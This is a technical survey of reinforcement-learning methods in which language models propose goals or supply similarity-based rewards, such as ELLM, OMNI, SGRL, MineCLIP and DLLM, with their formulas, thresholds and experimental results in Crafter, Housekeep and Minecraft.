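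A later test of ELLM gave less clear results. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, ran it in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, using DeepSeek-V3 to propose goals. After five million steps, ELLM scored 28.4% on a combined measure of the success rates for all 22 achievements, while PPO, a standard training algorithm without a language model, scored 24.8%. The results varied between runs by about 2.5 points for ELLM and 5.7 for PPO, so the difference is not firmly established. To save time and money, the researchers requested new goals only every 200 steps, by which time the agent could have left the scene the goals were meant for. The test therefore doesn't show how well DeepSeek-V3 would have worked with more frequent queries.

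Better models may also suggest goals that are too similar. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where participants chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model behaved much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step or adopt a persona helped only a little. The experiment did not test goals for reinforcement learning agents, but it gives a reason to measure the diversity of a newer model's suggestions instead of assuming it.

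### Choosing tasks the agent is ready to learn

OMNI (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) takes account of what the agent can already do and selects training tasks that are both learnable and interesting. The agent receives one task at a time and earns a reward only when it completes it, so OMNI influences exploration through the choice of tasks rather than through a similarity reward.

Statistics determine what is learnable. OMNI regularly tests the agent and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, p_recent and a slower one called p_gradual. Learning progress is the difference between them:

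progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates, where a few extra successes matter more. Leaving f aside, if a task's recent average has risen to 0.3 while the slower average is still 0.2, its progress is 0.1. Progress is 0 for tasks the agent always fails and for tasks it has fully mastered. The formula takes the absolute value, so progress is positive even when performance falls, and OMNI also returns to tasks the agent is forgetting.

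An agent that chooses tasks only by learning progress can end up practising endless small variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI therefore gives a language model a description of the environment, the tasks the agent does well and a list of candidate tasks, and asks which candidates people would find interesting. It multiplies the chance of choosing a task the model judges boring by 0.001, so the agent practises an interesting task about a thousand times as often as a boring one with equal learning progress.

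Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter without the survival elements. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. Agents that practised tasks at random learned 4 tasks, 3 of them interesting. Agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress learned 55, 9 of them interesting. When GPT-3 also judged which tasks were interesting, agents learned 82, including 14 of the interesting ones. In the grid world BabyAI, with GPT-4 as the judge, agents trained with the same three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 of 1,364 tasks, respectively.

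GPT-3's judgements worked almost as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But the researchers had created the boring tasks by changing a number, joining two tasks or rewording one. The experiments therefore show that a language model can recognise repetition, which is easier than predicting which of several quite different skills will be useful later.

In a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 invented the tasks as well as judging them. Its prompt listed what the agent could and could not yet do. When an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but had failed to pick up the apple, GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. It also wrote code to check whether the agent had succeeded. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when tasks were generated at random and chosen for practice by learning progress alone. Part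 of this advantage probably comes from GPT-4's tasks being easier, since a random task could have up to ten stages.

Zhang and colleagues expect that any model of what people find interesting will develop faults once a system optimises against it. A generator trained to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. They suggest updating the model with new human judgements as this happens.

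### Subgoals in a fixed order

When the designers already know the task, a language model can break it into steps. *Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) tests this in MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles with rooms, keys and locked doors. At the start of each episode, the language model receives the whole grid and lists the objects the agent should reach, in order, ending with the final goal. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it and receives one subgoal at a time.

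For reaching a subgoal, the agent earns a bonus of

r_goal = 1 − t_g / t_max

where t_g is the number of steps the agent took to reach it and t_max is the maximum length of the episode. The bonus has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward. If an episode can last 200 steps and the agent reaches a key after 50, r_goal is 0.75 and the agent earns an extra 0.15. A larger weight made the agent depend too heavily on subgoals that were often wrong.

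Querying a language model in every episode would have been slow, so the researchers measured the models' mistakes before training. They asked three open models, Llama3-70b, Qwen1.5-72b and DeepSeek-coder-33b, for subgoals on 1,000 levels of each puzzle and compared the answers with ideal ones. During training, a program supplied subgoals with errors at the rate measured for each model. This avoided queries during training but required a source of ideal subgoals, such as a human expert.

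Accuracy varied from puzzle to puzzle. In one with a key, a locked door and a ball, Qwen named 99.6% of the objects correctly. In the hardest maze, each model named about half of the objects correctly, but Llama got the whole list right on none of the 1,000 levels, Qwen on 1 and DeepSeek on 14. Each list had four subgoals, so if the errors were independent, each model would have got about 60 lists entirely right. The actual counts were lower, probably because the models kept missing the same part of the solution.

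As in Crafter, less accurate goals did not always lead to slower learning. In a large puzzle where DeepSeek was the least accurate of the three models, agents learned fastest from its subgoals. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that its mistakes sometimes placed a subgoal closer to the agent, so the agent earned rewards sooner. Rewarding agents for reaching subgoals mattered more than showing them the subgoals. Agents that saw the subgoals but earned nothing for reaching them failed on the harder puzzles, while agents that earned the rewards without seeing the subgoals learned about as well as those that had both. An agent trained without seeing the subgoals does not need the language model after training.

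### Writing the goal proposer as a program

A language model can also plan from history, reading a description of the task and the whole sequence of past states and goals before it chooses the next goal. This gives it the information that ELLM's prompt leaves out, but it requires a new query for every goal, and the prompt grows with the history.

Qi and colleagues' method, SGRL, avoids most of these queries by having a language model write a program that chooses the goals. DeepSeek-R1 designs the program, writes it in Python, then reviews and corrects it. The program reads a caption of the scene and returns three goals with weights that show their priority. Every two million steps, the language model receives a record of the agent's progress and updates the weights without changing the rest of the code.

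The prompt for the program lists every achievement in the game and the materials each tool requires, so it includes the wood pickaxe that Codex never suggested. Du and colleagues proposed this as one remedy for omissions. However, SGRL's results therefore show what a language model can do when given the game's rules, not whether it could have worked out the important goals on its own.

The goals form part of the agent's input, and a second language model lists the actions relevant to each goal so that SGRL can block the others. The blocking is strictest 40% of the way through training and stops for the last fifth. When the blocking stayed strict throughout, agents did about as well after five million steps but worse after ten million, scoring 38.5% against 43.9%.

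After five million steps in Craftax-Classic, SGRL scored 33.8%, compared with 28.4% for ELLM and 28.5% for AdaRefiner, which uses feedback from the agent to improve the language model's suggestions. SGRL was also the only method tested whose agents had collected a diamond by then. It ran at about 1,850 steps a second, roughly twenty times as fast as ELLM, but PPO without a language model was about seven times faster than SGRL.

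Removing the priorities lowered the score after ten million steps from 43.9% to 35.3%. Without them, the program did not set the diamond as a goal until after nine million steps, whereas with them it gave the diamond a small weight much earlier. Qi and colleagues suggest that this earlier weight led agents to attempt the harder achievements sooner.

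## How similarity to a goal becomes reward

GPT-4 generated household tasks for OMNI and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. ELLM instead relies on the similarity between a goal and a caption of what the agent has just done.

### From an action to a bonus

A component called the transition captioner writes this caption. It receives the observation before an action, the action itself and the observation afterwards. In Crafter, captioning is simple because every action already has a name. For example, an agent that chooses "eat cow" in front of a cow gets the caption "eat cow". In Housekeep, the captioner uses the simulator's record of where each visible object is.

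SentenceBERT then turns the caption c and the k proposed goals g₁, …, g_k into embeddings. Writing E for this network, Du and colleagues measure the similarity between the caption and goal number i as

s_i = cos(E(c), E(g_i))

The bonus is the highest of these similarities, provided it exceeds a threshold T:

r_bonus = max(s₁, …, s_k) if this is greater than T, and 0 otherwise

One step of training runs as follows:

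1. The state captioner describes the scene, and the language model proposes goals.
2. The program deletes any goal the agent has already achieved in this episode.
3. The agent takes an action.
4. The transition captioner describes what happened.
5. The program computes the similarity between this caption and each remaining goal, and keeps the highest.
6. If that similarity exceeds T, the agent earns it as a bonus. Otherwise it earns nothing.
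7. The program stores the step, and the learning algorithm (DQN in these experiments) updates the policy.

The formula takes the maximum similarity, so an action that resembles several goals earns only one bonus. If it added the similarities instead, a list containing "chop tree", "cut down tree" and "chop wood" could nearly triple the bonus for felling one tree.

The right threshold depends on how the captions are worded, and it matters much more when their wording varies. The published command for running ELLM with a GPT model sets the threshold, T, at 0.99. An exact match has a similarity of 1, and because Crafter's captions and most of the goals consist of a verb and a noun, little else is likely to exceed 0.99. At that setting, the similarity reward is close to a plain check for the same words. *DSADF* (2025), which follows ELLM in pretraining its Crafter agent, also ties each action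 to a verb and a noun.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent chops a tree while the list of goals contains "chop tree" and "chop grass". The caption is a full sentence, and its similarity is 0.97 to "chop tree" and 0.62 to "chop grass". These numbers are invented. The table shows the bonus for chopping a first tree, and then a second after the once-per-episode filter has removed "chop tree".

| Goals on the list | Highest similarity | Bonus at T = 0.5 | Bonus at T = 0.9 |
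|---|---|---|---|
| "chop tree" and "chop grass" | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "chop grass" only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |

At the lower threshold, the agent earns 0.62 for the second tree as though it had chopped grass. This false positive reward is almost two thirds as large as the correct one. If the program also removes "chop grass" from the list, the agent can't earn anything for actually chopping grass later in the episode.

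The two thresholds gave the same result for the first tree only because the reward used the maximum similarity across goals. The similarity to "chop grass" was above 0.5 from the start, but another goal matched better and determined the reward. A designer who checked the bonus only on first attempts would miss the problem.

A higher threshold prevents this mistake but can cause a false negative, where the agent earns no reward for a right act. At T = 0.99, it would earn nothing even for the first tree, which has a similarity of 0.97. A good threshold has to be above the similarities of wrong acts and below those of right ones, and such a threshold may not exist.

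### One payment per goal in each episode

Without the once-per-episode filter, the agent could repeat an easy goal and receive the same bonus at every step. Walking ten steps to a new object would mean missing ten bonuses, and the new goal would give no more reward per step than the old one.

When Du and colleagues removed the filter in both Crafter and Housekeep, the agents learned only to repeat a small set of easy goals and did not explore widely. The language model was still suggesting goals at every step, so sensible suggestions are not enough to make an agent explore. Part of ELLM's effect comes from the filter, a novelty rule much like the one in BeBold, which rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode.

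The filter also discourages useful repetition. One of the later test tasks in Crafter was to chop four trees in a row, but while training with the filter, an agent earned no reward for chopping the second, third or fourth tree.

### Telling the agent its goals

The agent can earn the bonus without being given the language model's suggestions. In the goal-free version of ELLM, the agent receives the game screen and an embedding of the scene's caption, and must learn by trial and error which actions earn a bonus. In the goal-conditioned version, it also receives an embedding of the current goals. Both versions use the same reward formula.

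Because of the filter, chopping a tree earns a bonus the first time and nothing the second time, although the scene may look almost the same. The goal-free agent sees only the last four frames and the caption, so it has to infer whether the bonus is still available from clues such as the wood it is carrying. Knowing the goals should help, because the goal-conditioned agent receives the filtered list, which no longer includes "chop tree" after the first time.

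Du and colleagues found no significant advantage from goal conditioning during pretraining. They suggest that an agent that isn't given the goals may infer the likely ones from the scene. A goal-conditioned agent also has more to learn, because it must learn how the goal's embedding relates to reward. Goal conditioning is more likely to help after pretraining, when people can direct the agent by giving it a goal in words.

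The program joins all the goals into one text and computes a single embedding, so replacing one goal changes the whole embedding that the network receives. Du and colleagues suspect that this is why goal-conditioned agents in Housekeep got worse for a while when training on the task reward began. They also tried embedding each goal separately and then adding or joining the results, but saw no improvement.

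### A captioner that learns from examples

A real kitchen has no simulator to label every action, so Du and colleagues tested a captioner that learned from 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. They made each synthetic description by picking at random from a set of three to eight wordings for that kind of event.

The captioner receives embeddings of the screen before and after the action, along with the changes in the player's inventory and in the set of objects in view. The embeddings come from CLIP, an OpenAI network that gives an image and a text similar embeddings when they match. A trained network converts these inputs into ten units of input for GPT-2, an early language model, which writes the caption. Sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood" and "You just stared at the sea" replaced the labels "chop tree" and "attack zombie". The researchers lowered T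 to 0.5 to allow for the more varied wording.

They then checked the rewards on games played by an expert agent, using between 27 and 100 examples of each achievement. The false negative rate averaged 11%. For "chop grass" it was 100%, because people had described the action's result, collecting a sapling, and those captions were not similar enough to the goal.

The captioner often produced false positives, especially between goals that shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". When the agent chopped a tree, the captioner would very probably detect "chop grass" as well as "chop tree". An agent could therefore earn the bonus for chopping grass by chopping a tree, though it could not earn that bonus by actually chopping grass.

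Changing the threshold could not have fixed this pair of goals. When compared with "chop grass", captions of chopping grass did not exceed a similarity of 0.5, while captions of chopping trees usually did. Any threshold low enough to reward chopping grass would therefore still have rewarded chopping trees. The problem comes from the captions and their embeddings, so a fix has to change one of those or the rule for comparing them.

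Agents trained with this captioner unlocked fewer achievements, and the drop was larger for ELLM than for the methods it was compared with. Du and colleagues plot the drop from three runs but do not give its size as a number. They describe ELLM as robust overall to the imperfect captions, but they advise users of their code not to use the learned captioner for most experiments because it slows training significantly and worsens the results.

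Captioning would probably be harder in a real kitchen. In this experiment, the captioner received the inventory and the visible objects as data, and a program still decided which actions had succeeded before the captioner described them. The results therefore show more about the effect of varied wording than about the difficulty of recognising events from a camera.

### Comparing images with text directly

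Networks such as CLIP make it possible to leave out the captioner. The reward can simply be the cosine similarity between the embedding of what the agent sees and the embedding of the goal:

r = cos(E_image(x), E_text(g))

Here x is the current image. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this formula in place of the task reward. The goal's embedding stays the same throughout training, so the program computes it only once. Agents learned most of the tested tasks with little adjustment of the prompts, but in one set of tasks they succeeded only with the largest publicly available version of CLIP. The rewards improved when the game looked more realistic, for example when the researchers drew a mountain texture behind a car that had to climb a hill.

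A raw similarity is hard to interpret, since 0.3 might be a good match for one goal and a poor one for another. A common solution is to compare each goal with rivals. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) converts the similarities s_j between the image and a whole set of goals into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the probability of its goal exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The method draws the rival goals from a list of tasks known to be possible and keeps them fixed during training so that the reward does not vary at random.

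In the tree example, with τ = 0.1, the invented similarities of 0.97 to "chop tree" and 0.62 to "chop grass" become probabilities of about 97% and 3%. The agent would earn nothing for "chop grass", as long as "chop tree" was still among the goals being compared after the agent had achieved it.

The comparison can also go wrong when nothing on the list fits. Suppose the agent drinks water, and the similarities are 0.05 to "chop tree" and 0.30 to "chop grass". Both are poor matches, but the comparison still gives "chop grass" a probability of about 92%. The list needs to include something close to whatever the agent might do.

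### Scoring short videos

A single image often can't show what an agent is doing. A player who faces a cow may be about to milk it, attack it or walk past. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, which compares a goal with the last 16 frames of a Minecraft game. The researchers started from CLIP and trained it further on 640,000 YouTube clips, each paired with the words spoken over it.

The program uses 16 frames at a time. Only one is new at each step, so the program stores the features of the other fifteen and processes only the new frame. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which still uses MineCLIP for some tasks, gives no reward for the opening frames because its program waits until it has 16.

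MineCLIP also compares the goal with rivals. If P is the probability that the video matches the goal and N is the number of texts in the comparison, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

The amount subtracted, 1/N, is the chance of picking the right text by guessing. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses 31 rival texts, so N is 32 and the subtraction is about 0.03. A probability of 0.40 then gives a reward of 0.37, while a probability of 0.02 gives none. As the match improves, the reward rises from 0 without the sudden jump at ELLM's threshold.

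In *MineDojo*, agents rewarded with the formula above succeeded in 83.5% of attempts to hunt a cow and 64.5% of attempts to milk one. Without the subtraction, when the reward was P itself, those rates were 0% and 8.6%.

The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of agents trained with several different rewards on the eight Minecraft tasks in which a program could check for success. All the agents also earned a task reward for succeeding. One version of MineCLIP uses the order of the frames, and a faster version averages the frames, which loses their order.

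| Task | MineCLIP, frames in order | MineCLIP, frames averaged | Hand-written reward | CLIP without Minecraft training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 0 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 0 | 13.6 | 0 |
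| Fight an enderman | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Ordinary CLIP did not help here, possibly because Minecraft's blocky animals look unlike real ones. Agents that earned only the task reward succeeded at fighting spiders 47.8% of the time, more often than agents with the CLIP bonus, so a misleading bonus can be worse than none. The order of the frames mattered a lot for the animal tasks, but the version that averaged the frames did better against zombies.

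*MineDojo* describes MineCLIP as comparable to the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only eight tasks and results varied widely between runs. The 64.5% success rate for milking a cow, for example, has a standard deviation of 37 points. The hand-written reward was also several times as successful with sheep.

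Four further tasks, such as digging a hole, had no program to check whether the agent had succeeded. MineCLIP provided the only reward for these tasks and was also used to judge success. Its judgements agreed closely with people's on 200 recorded attempts per task. But when the same network is used for both reward and evaluation, the evaluation can't detect an agent that has learned to score well without doing the task.

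### Rewarding progress towards a match

An agent can keep earning a MineCLIP reward by keeping the right thing in view. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that the score stays similarly high whenever the object named in the goal is visible, whatever the agent does. *MineDojo* describes agents that stared at an object without approaching it. For goals that involve stationary things, it therefore rewards the change in probability from one step to the next:

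r_t = P_t − P_(t−1)

When the reward is the change in similarity rather than its level, an agent earns nothing by standing still, and turning away from the object loses as much reward as turning towards it gained. This is close to potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a state's score to the reward. The formula suited portals and oceans but not moving animals. Success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 0 when this formula replaced rewarding the level.

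*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) rewards the agent only when the MineCLIP score, averaged over 50 steps, reaches a new high for the episode. The reward is 0.005 times the amount by which this average exceeds 21. An average of 25 therefore gives a reward of 0.02, compared with 1 for obtaining the item. This rule works much like ELLM's filter, since an agent can't be rewarded twice for the same match in an episode, but it still rewards gradual improvement.

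*RoboCLIP* (2023) gives the agent a single reward at the end of the episode, based on the similarity between the whole video and the task description. The agent therefore can't collect a separate reward for every moment it lingers near the right object, but it also gets little help in working out which of its actions mattered.

*MineDojo* notes that the reward also becomes much less reliable when the footage is jerky. People's Minecraft videos are mostly smooth, but an agent in training jerks the camera around, so the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy from step to step. A bonus based on game labels, like ELLM's, does not depend on how steadily the agent moves the camera.

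### With or without a captioner

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer. The test was whether each method's score rose from one stage of completion to the next, using images from four stages in each of six episodes, which gave 18 comparisons. CLIP got 13 right. The best captioning methods, in which one model described the image and a second network compared the description with the goal, got 12. A difference of one comparison is too small to favour either approach. CLIP also had help from a term, absent from the captioning methods, that penalised similarity to the episode's first image.

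The difference in speed was much clearer. CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image, and captioning took about 2 seconds. Scoring every step of a five-million-step run one image at a time would take about seven hours with CLIP and 116 days with captions. ELLM avoided this delay in its main Crafter experiments only because the game already supplied names for the actions.

The captions also introduced errors. The model sometimes described a peg as partly inserted when it was lying on the table. If the prompt contained a goal phrased as an action, such as opening a drawer by its handle, the caption tended to repeat its wording before the robot had done anything, which raised the similarity. When the prompt offered the phrase "No actions completed" for doubtful cases, the model used it for every image, and the method got none of the 18 comparisons right.

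Captions still have the advantage that people can read them. The problem with "chop grass" was easy to diagnose because the captions mentioned a sapling. A direct comparison gives only a number, and finding out why it is high requires further experiments.

In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Adeniji, Xie and their co-workers question whether similarity between images and text is good enough to replace a task reward. They propose using it only in pretraining, as ELLM does with similarity between texts. Errors in the bonus then matter less, as long as later training can correct the habits those errors produced.

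*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of obtaining rewards from a language model: having it state a reward as a number, choose the better of two observations, write the reward as code, or supply embeddings for a similarity reward. The tests covered web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot control. Agents trained on similarity rewards performed worst overall, and those trained on choices between observations performed best. The agents received no task reward, and the embeddings came from general models instead of a network like SentenceBERT, which specialises in comparing sentences. The result is therefore stronger evidence against replacing the task reward entirely with similarity than against ELLM's use of similarity to match short action labels.

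## What agents trained on proposed goals learned

Du and colleagues pretrained their agents on the similarity reward alone, then examined which useful skills the agents had learned and whether those skills helped on a real task later.

### The Crafter experiment

The experiment used the 260-action version of Crafter, in which an agent can attempt nonsensical actions, such as drinking a furnace, as well as useful ones, such as chopping a tree. Du and colleagues made the game easier for every method by increasing the damage the player did to enemies and requiring one piece of wood for a crafting table instead of two. The methods ranked in the same order without these changes.

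During pretraining, the agents' only reward was the exploration bonus. The researchers counted how many of the game's 22 achievements an agent unlocked per episode, but did not add this count to its reward. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. All the agents learned with DQN, and in the main comparison they all received the game screen and an embedding of the scene's caption, so the methods differed mainly in what the bonus rewarded.

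| Method | What earned the bonus | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Any sensible goal that was feasible at that moment, once per episode | The cost of the language model's mistakes and omissions |
| Novelty | Any action attempted in front of the right object, sensible or not, once per episode | The value of common sense |
| Uniform | Goals drawn at random from the same list as Novelty, with no once-per-episode filter | The value of the filter |
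| APT | States whose embeddings lay far from their neighbours | The value of goals, compared with spreading out over states |
| RND | Observations that a network predicted badly | The value of goals, compared with seeking the unfamiliar |

ELLM unlocked about 6 achievements per episode and the oracle about 9. Novelty, APT and RND each averaged fewer than 3. In a further test, NovelD performed much like the other novelty methods.

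The most informative comparison is between the oracle and Novelty. They used the same filter and the same exact check for success, and the only difference was that Novelty also rewarded nonsensical actions such as drinking a tree. Removing those bonuses more than tripled the number of achievements. An agent trained on Novelty could earn many easy, pointless bonuses, and collecting them took time away from anything useful. ELLM's number of achievements fell roughly midway between the two, although nearly a third of its rewarded goals were not sensible.

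Even the oracle's agents unlocked fewer than half of the 22 achievements in an average episode. Better suggestions from a language model would therefore not have been enough to master the game, because an agent must also learn the long sequences of actions that the harder achievements require. ELLM's agents typically learned to place crafting tables and attack cows, but not to make wood swords, which takes two pieces of wood and a table.

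Every method did better with the caption as input, but APT and RND still unlocked fewer than 3 achievements, so a description of the scene did not make up for a bonus that did not depend on which actions were useful.

### Seven later tasks

Du and colleagues next gave agents seven tasks, each with its own reward. Some tasks used skills that most agents had practised, and others required new combinations of skills.

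| Task | What the agent had to do | Had agents practised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Place crafting table | Chop a tree and place a table | Most had |
| Attack cow | Chase a cow and attack it | Most had |
| Make wood sword | Chop a tree, place a table, chop a second tree and make the sword at the table | Rarely or never |
| Mine stone | Do the same with a wood pickaxe, then find stone and mine it | Not the full chain |
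| Deforestation | Chop four trees in a row | Usually one tree, since the filter discouraged more |
| Gardening | Collect water, then chop grass | Perhaps each part, but not the sequence |
| Plant row | Place two plants in a row | No, because the captions had no concept of a row |

Results varied widely between tasks and between runs of the same method. ELLM's agents learned reliably on tasks that used a skill they had practised. On the wood sword task, a run's progress depended on how soon the agent happened to make a sword. The goal-conditioned version of ELLM did best on average, and only the two versions of ELLM succeeded at least some of the time on all seven tasks.

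Two details weaken this result. The goal-conditioned agents received the sequence of subgoals that led to each task, while the RND and APT agents did not, so these instructions may explain part of the goal-conditioned agents' lead. The goal-free version offers a fairer comparison. The stone task was also so hard that every pretraining method failed when only mining stone earned a reward. Du and colleagues therefore rewarded each step along the way, which gave agents some of the guidance that an exploration bonus is supposed to provide.

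### What happened when the bonus was removed

Fine-tuning, or continuing to train the pretrained network on the task reward, worked poorly in Crafter for every method. Early in fine-tuning, agents often unlearned all their useful behaviour, including moving around to interact with objects. This also happened to agents trained on the oracle's goals, so errors in the language model's goals were not the cause.

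Du and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the frequent bonuses that a DQN agent learned from in pretraining and the much rarer task reward. Suppose the agent's network estimates a high return for walking towards a tree, because chopping the tree and placing a table used to earn bonuses, but the new task rewards only attacking a cow. The agent walks to the tree, chops it and earns nothing, and training lowers the estimates for both the walking and the chopping. After enough such episodes, the estimate for walking can fall below those of actions the agent has hardly tried. The agent then stops walking to trees, although it also needs to walk to find a cow.

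A lower learning rate, frozen early layers of the network, less random exploration at the start, and task rewards rescaled to the size of the old bonuses reduced the problem but did not solve it. These changes also made the agents learn more slowly or finish with worse results than agents trained from scratch. Rescaling came closest to testing the explanation directly. Its partial success suggests that the size of the rewards was part of the problem, but rescaling could not make rare rewards frequent.

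Training worked better when the frozen pretrained policy chose half of the actions that a new agent would otherwise have taken at random, a method the researchers call guided exploration. The new agent had no inflated estimates of future reward to correct, and the frozen policy kept what it had learned. For example, the old policy might walk to a tree and chop it, giving the new agent wood much sooner than random actions would have.

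With guided exploration, the bonus has little direct effect on the final agent's behaviour. Du and colleagues list 1% as the lowest exploration rate for Crafter. If exploration falls to that level, the old policy chooses only one action in 200. The new agent learned the rest of its behaviour from the task reward, using experience that the old policy helped it find.

Adeniji, Xie and their co-workers hoped that later training could correct bad habits left by a faulty bonus. In Crafter, fine-tuning erased the good habits along with the bad ones. Guided exploration keeps the good habits available to the new agent, but it also keeps any useless actions that the old policy learned.

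### Tidying rooms in Housekeep

In Crafter, a single action can have the same name as a goal, but in Housekeep the robot has to work towards each goal in small steps, by turning, walking, looking down and picking things up. In the third of the four scenes, five objects were out of place: a pack of cola cans, an electric heater, a helmet, a golf ball and a fruit snack. To score 100%, the robot had to put all five where people had judged that they belong.

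Agents trained for 4 million steps on the bonus alone and then for 1 million on the task reward for correct placements. The researchers compared ELLM with RND, APT and a new version of Novelty that rewarded each new act of picking up or placing an object. Because a bonus for handling objects already gives agents a strong hint about the task, any advantage ELLM has over this version of Novelty has to come from the language model's suggestions about where objects belong.

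ELLM had a higher success rate than the alternatives during pretraining in three of the four scenes, and a much higher one in the first two. The language model also recognised the largest share of correct placements in those first two scenes. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between scenes to the model's errors. This is plausible, because an agent gets no reward for a correct placement that the model has rejected. But the scenes also contained different objects and furniture, and four scenes are too few to separate these causes.

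After fine-tuning, ELLM matched or beat the other methods, especially where pretraining had gone well. Unlike in Crafter, the agents had only minor losses when the task reward replaced the pretraining reward. This supports the mismatch explanation, because the two rewards were nearly the same. Agents earned both for suitable placements, and the main difference was whether a language model or people determined which placements were suitable. RND and APT, whose bonuses had less in common with the task, did relatively better with guided exploration than with fine-tuning, but ELLM still matched or beat them.

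The similarity also limits what Housekeep can show about transfer. Du and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where exploring reasonable goals would help a lot with the later task. An agent pretrained to tidy a room then had to tidy the same room by slightly different standards. Crafter's gardening and planting tasks were harder tests of whether old skills help with new goals.

### Rewarding goals in imagined play

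ELLM gets goals from the language model at every step and rewards the agent only for what it does next. In DLLM, the method in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, a suggested goal can influence a longer stretch of behaviour. DLLM uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will follow each action. The agent can then practise on sequences the network generates, which researchers call imagined play, as well as learning from the game.

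DLLM's training works as follows in Crafter:

1. GPT-4 suggests five goals every ten steps, and the program stores them with the agent's experience.
2. The world model starts from a stored moment and predicts the next 15 steps. Its predictions include the task reward and the embedding of a caption for each transition.
3. The program compares these predicted captions with the stored goals and computes a bonus.
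4. The policy learns from the predicted task reward plus the bonus.

The bonus at imagined step t is

r_bonus = α × Σ w_k × i_k

Here α sets the weight of the bonus, i_k is the current value of goal k, and w_k is the cosine similarity between the predicted caption and goal k, or 0 if that similarity is 0.5 or lower. Each goal counts only at the first step in the imagined sequence where its similarity exceeds 0.5.

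RND determines the value i_k, but it measures the novelty of a goal's embedding instead of a game screen, so its error e_k falls as the goal becomes familiar. DLLM then standardises the error:

i_k = (e_k − m) / σ

where m and σ are running estimates of a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose α is 1, and the agent reaches one goal with a similarity of 0.8 and a value of 1.5. The bonus is 1.2. If the same step also matches a second goal with a similarity of 0.6 and a value of 0.5, the total rises to 1.5, since DLLM adds the matches where ELLM takes only the best one. Taken literally, the formula also makes the bonus negative for goals whose error is below the mean, so an agent would lose reward for returning to them.

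### How much DLLM improved results

The paper reports that DLLM outperformed the strongest comparison method in each environment, by 41.8% in HomeGrid, 21.1% in Crafter and 9.9% in Minecraft. HomeGrid is a small simulated house where a robot follows instructions, such as finding an object or putting it in the right bin. In the Minecraft task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond.

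The HomeGrid figure depends on the set-up. The 2024 preprint of *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* gave an improvement of 27.7% after 10 million steps, on a map reduced from 14 by 12 squares to 10 by 10. The published experiment ran for 50 million steps. In Minecraft, the 9.9% improvement is less than one milestone. DLLM averaged 10.0 milestones, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3, a world-model method without language.

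Crafter's overall score combines all 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones. After a million steps, DLLM scored 26.4%, a relative improvement of 21.1% over the 21.8% scored by Achievement Distillation, a method without a language model. Their average task rewards were almost equal, at 12.4 and 12.6 respectively. DLLM's agents were therefore better at hard achievements, such as making stone tools and collecting iron, without earning more reward. After five million steps, DLLM scored 38.1% with a reward of 15.4, while human experts scored 50.5% with a reward of 14.3.

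SPRING, a method in which GPT-4 chooses the actions directly, scored 27.3%, slightly more than DLLM did after a million steps. SPRING had help from one program that described the game accurately and another that turned GPT-4's answers into actions.

DLLM's designers changed its parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The scores below are for Crafter after a million steps.

| Version of DLLM | Score |
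|---|---|
| Full method with GPT-4 | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 24.4% |
| Half the weight on the bonus | 23.9% |
| Double the weight on the bonus | 20.3% |
| Goals suggested without a description of the agent's situation | 19.2% |
| Repeated rewards for the same goal in an imagined sequence | 17.1% |
| Goals whose value never falls | 14.3% |

For comparison, DreamerV3 scored 14.5%, and Dynalang, a world-model method that also uses language, scored 16.4%. When the value of goals never fell, DLLM was no better than DreamerV3. These agents did slightly better early in training and much worse later, because they kept repeating skills they had already learned. This agrees with ELLM's results without its filter and suggests that rules against repetition matter at least as much as the quality of the goals.

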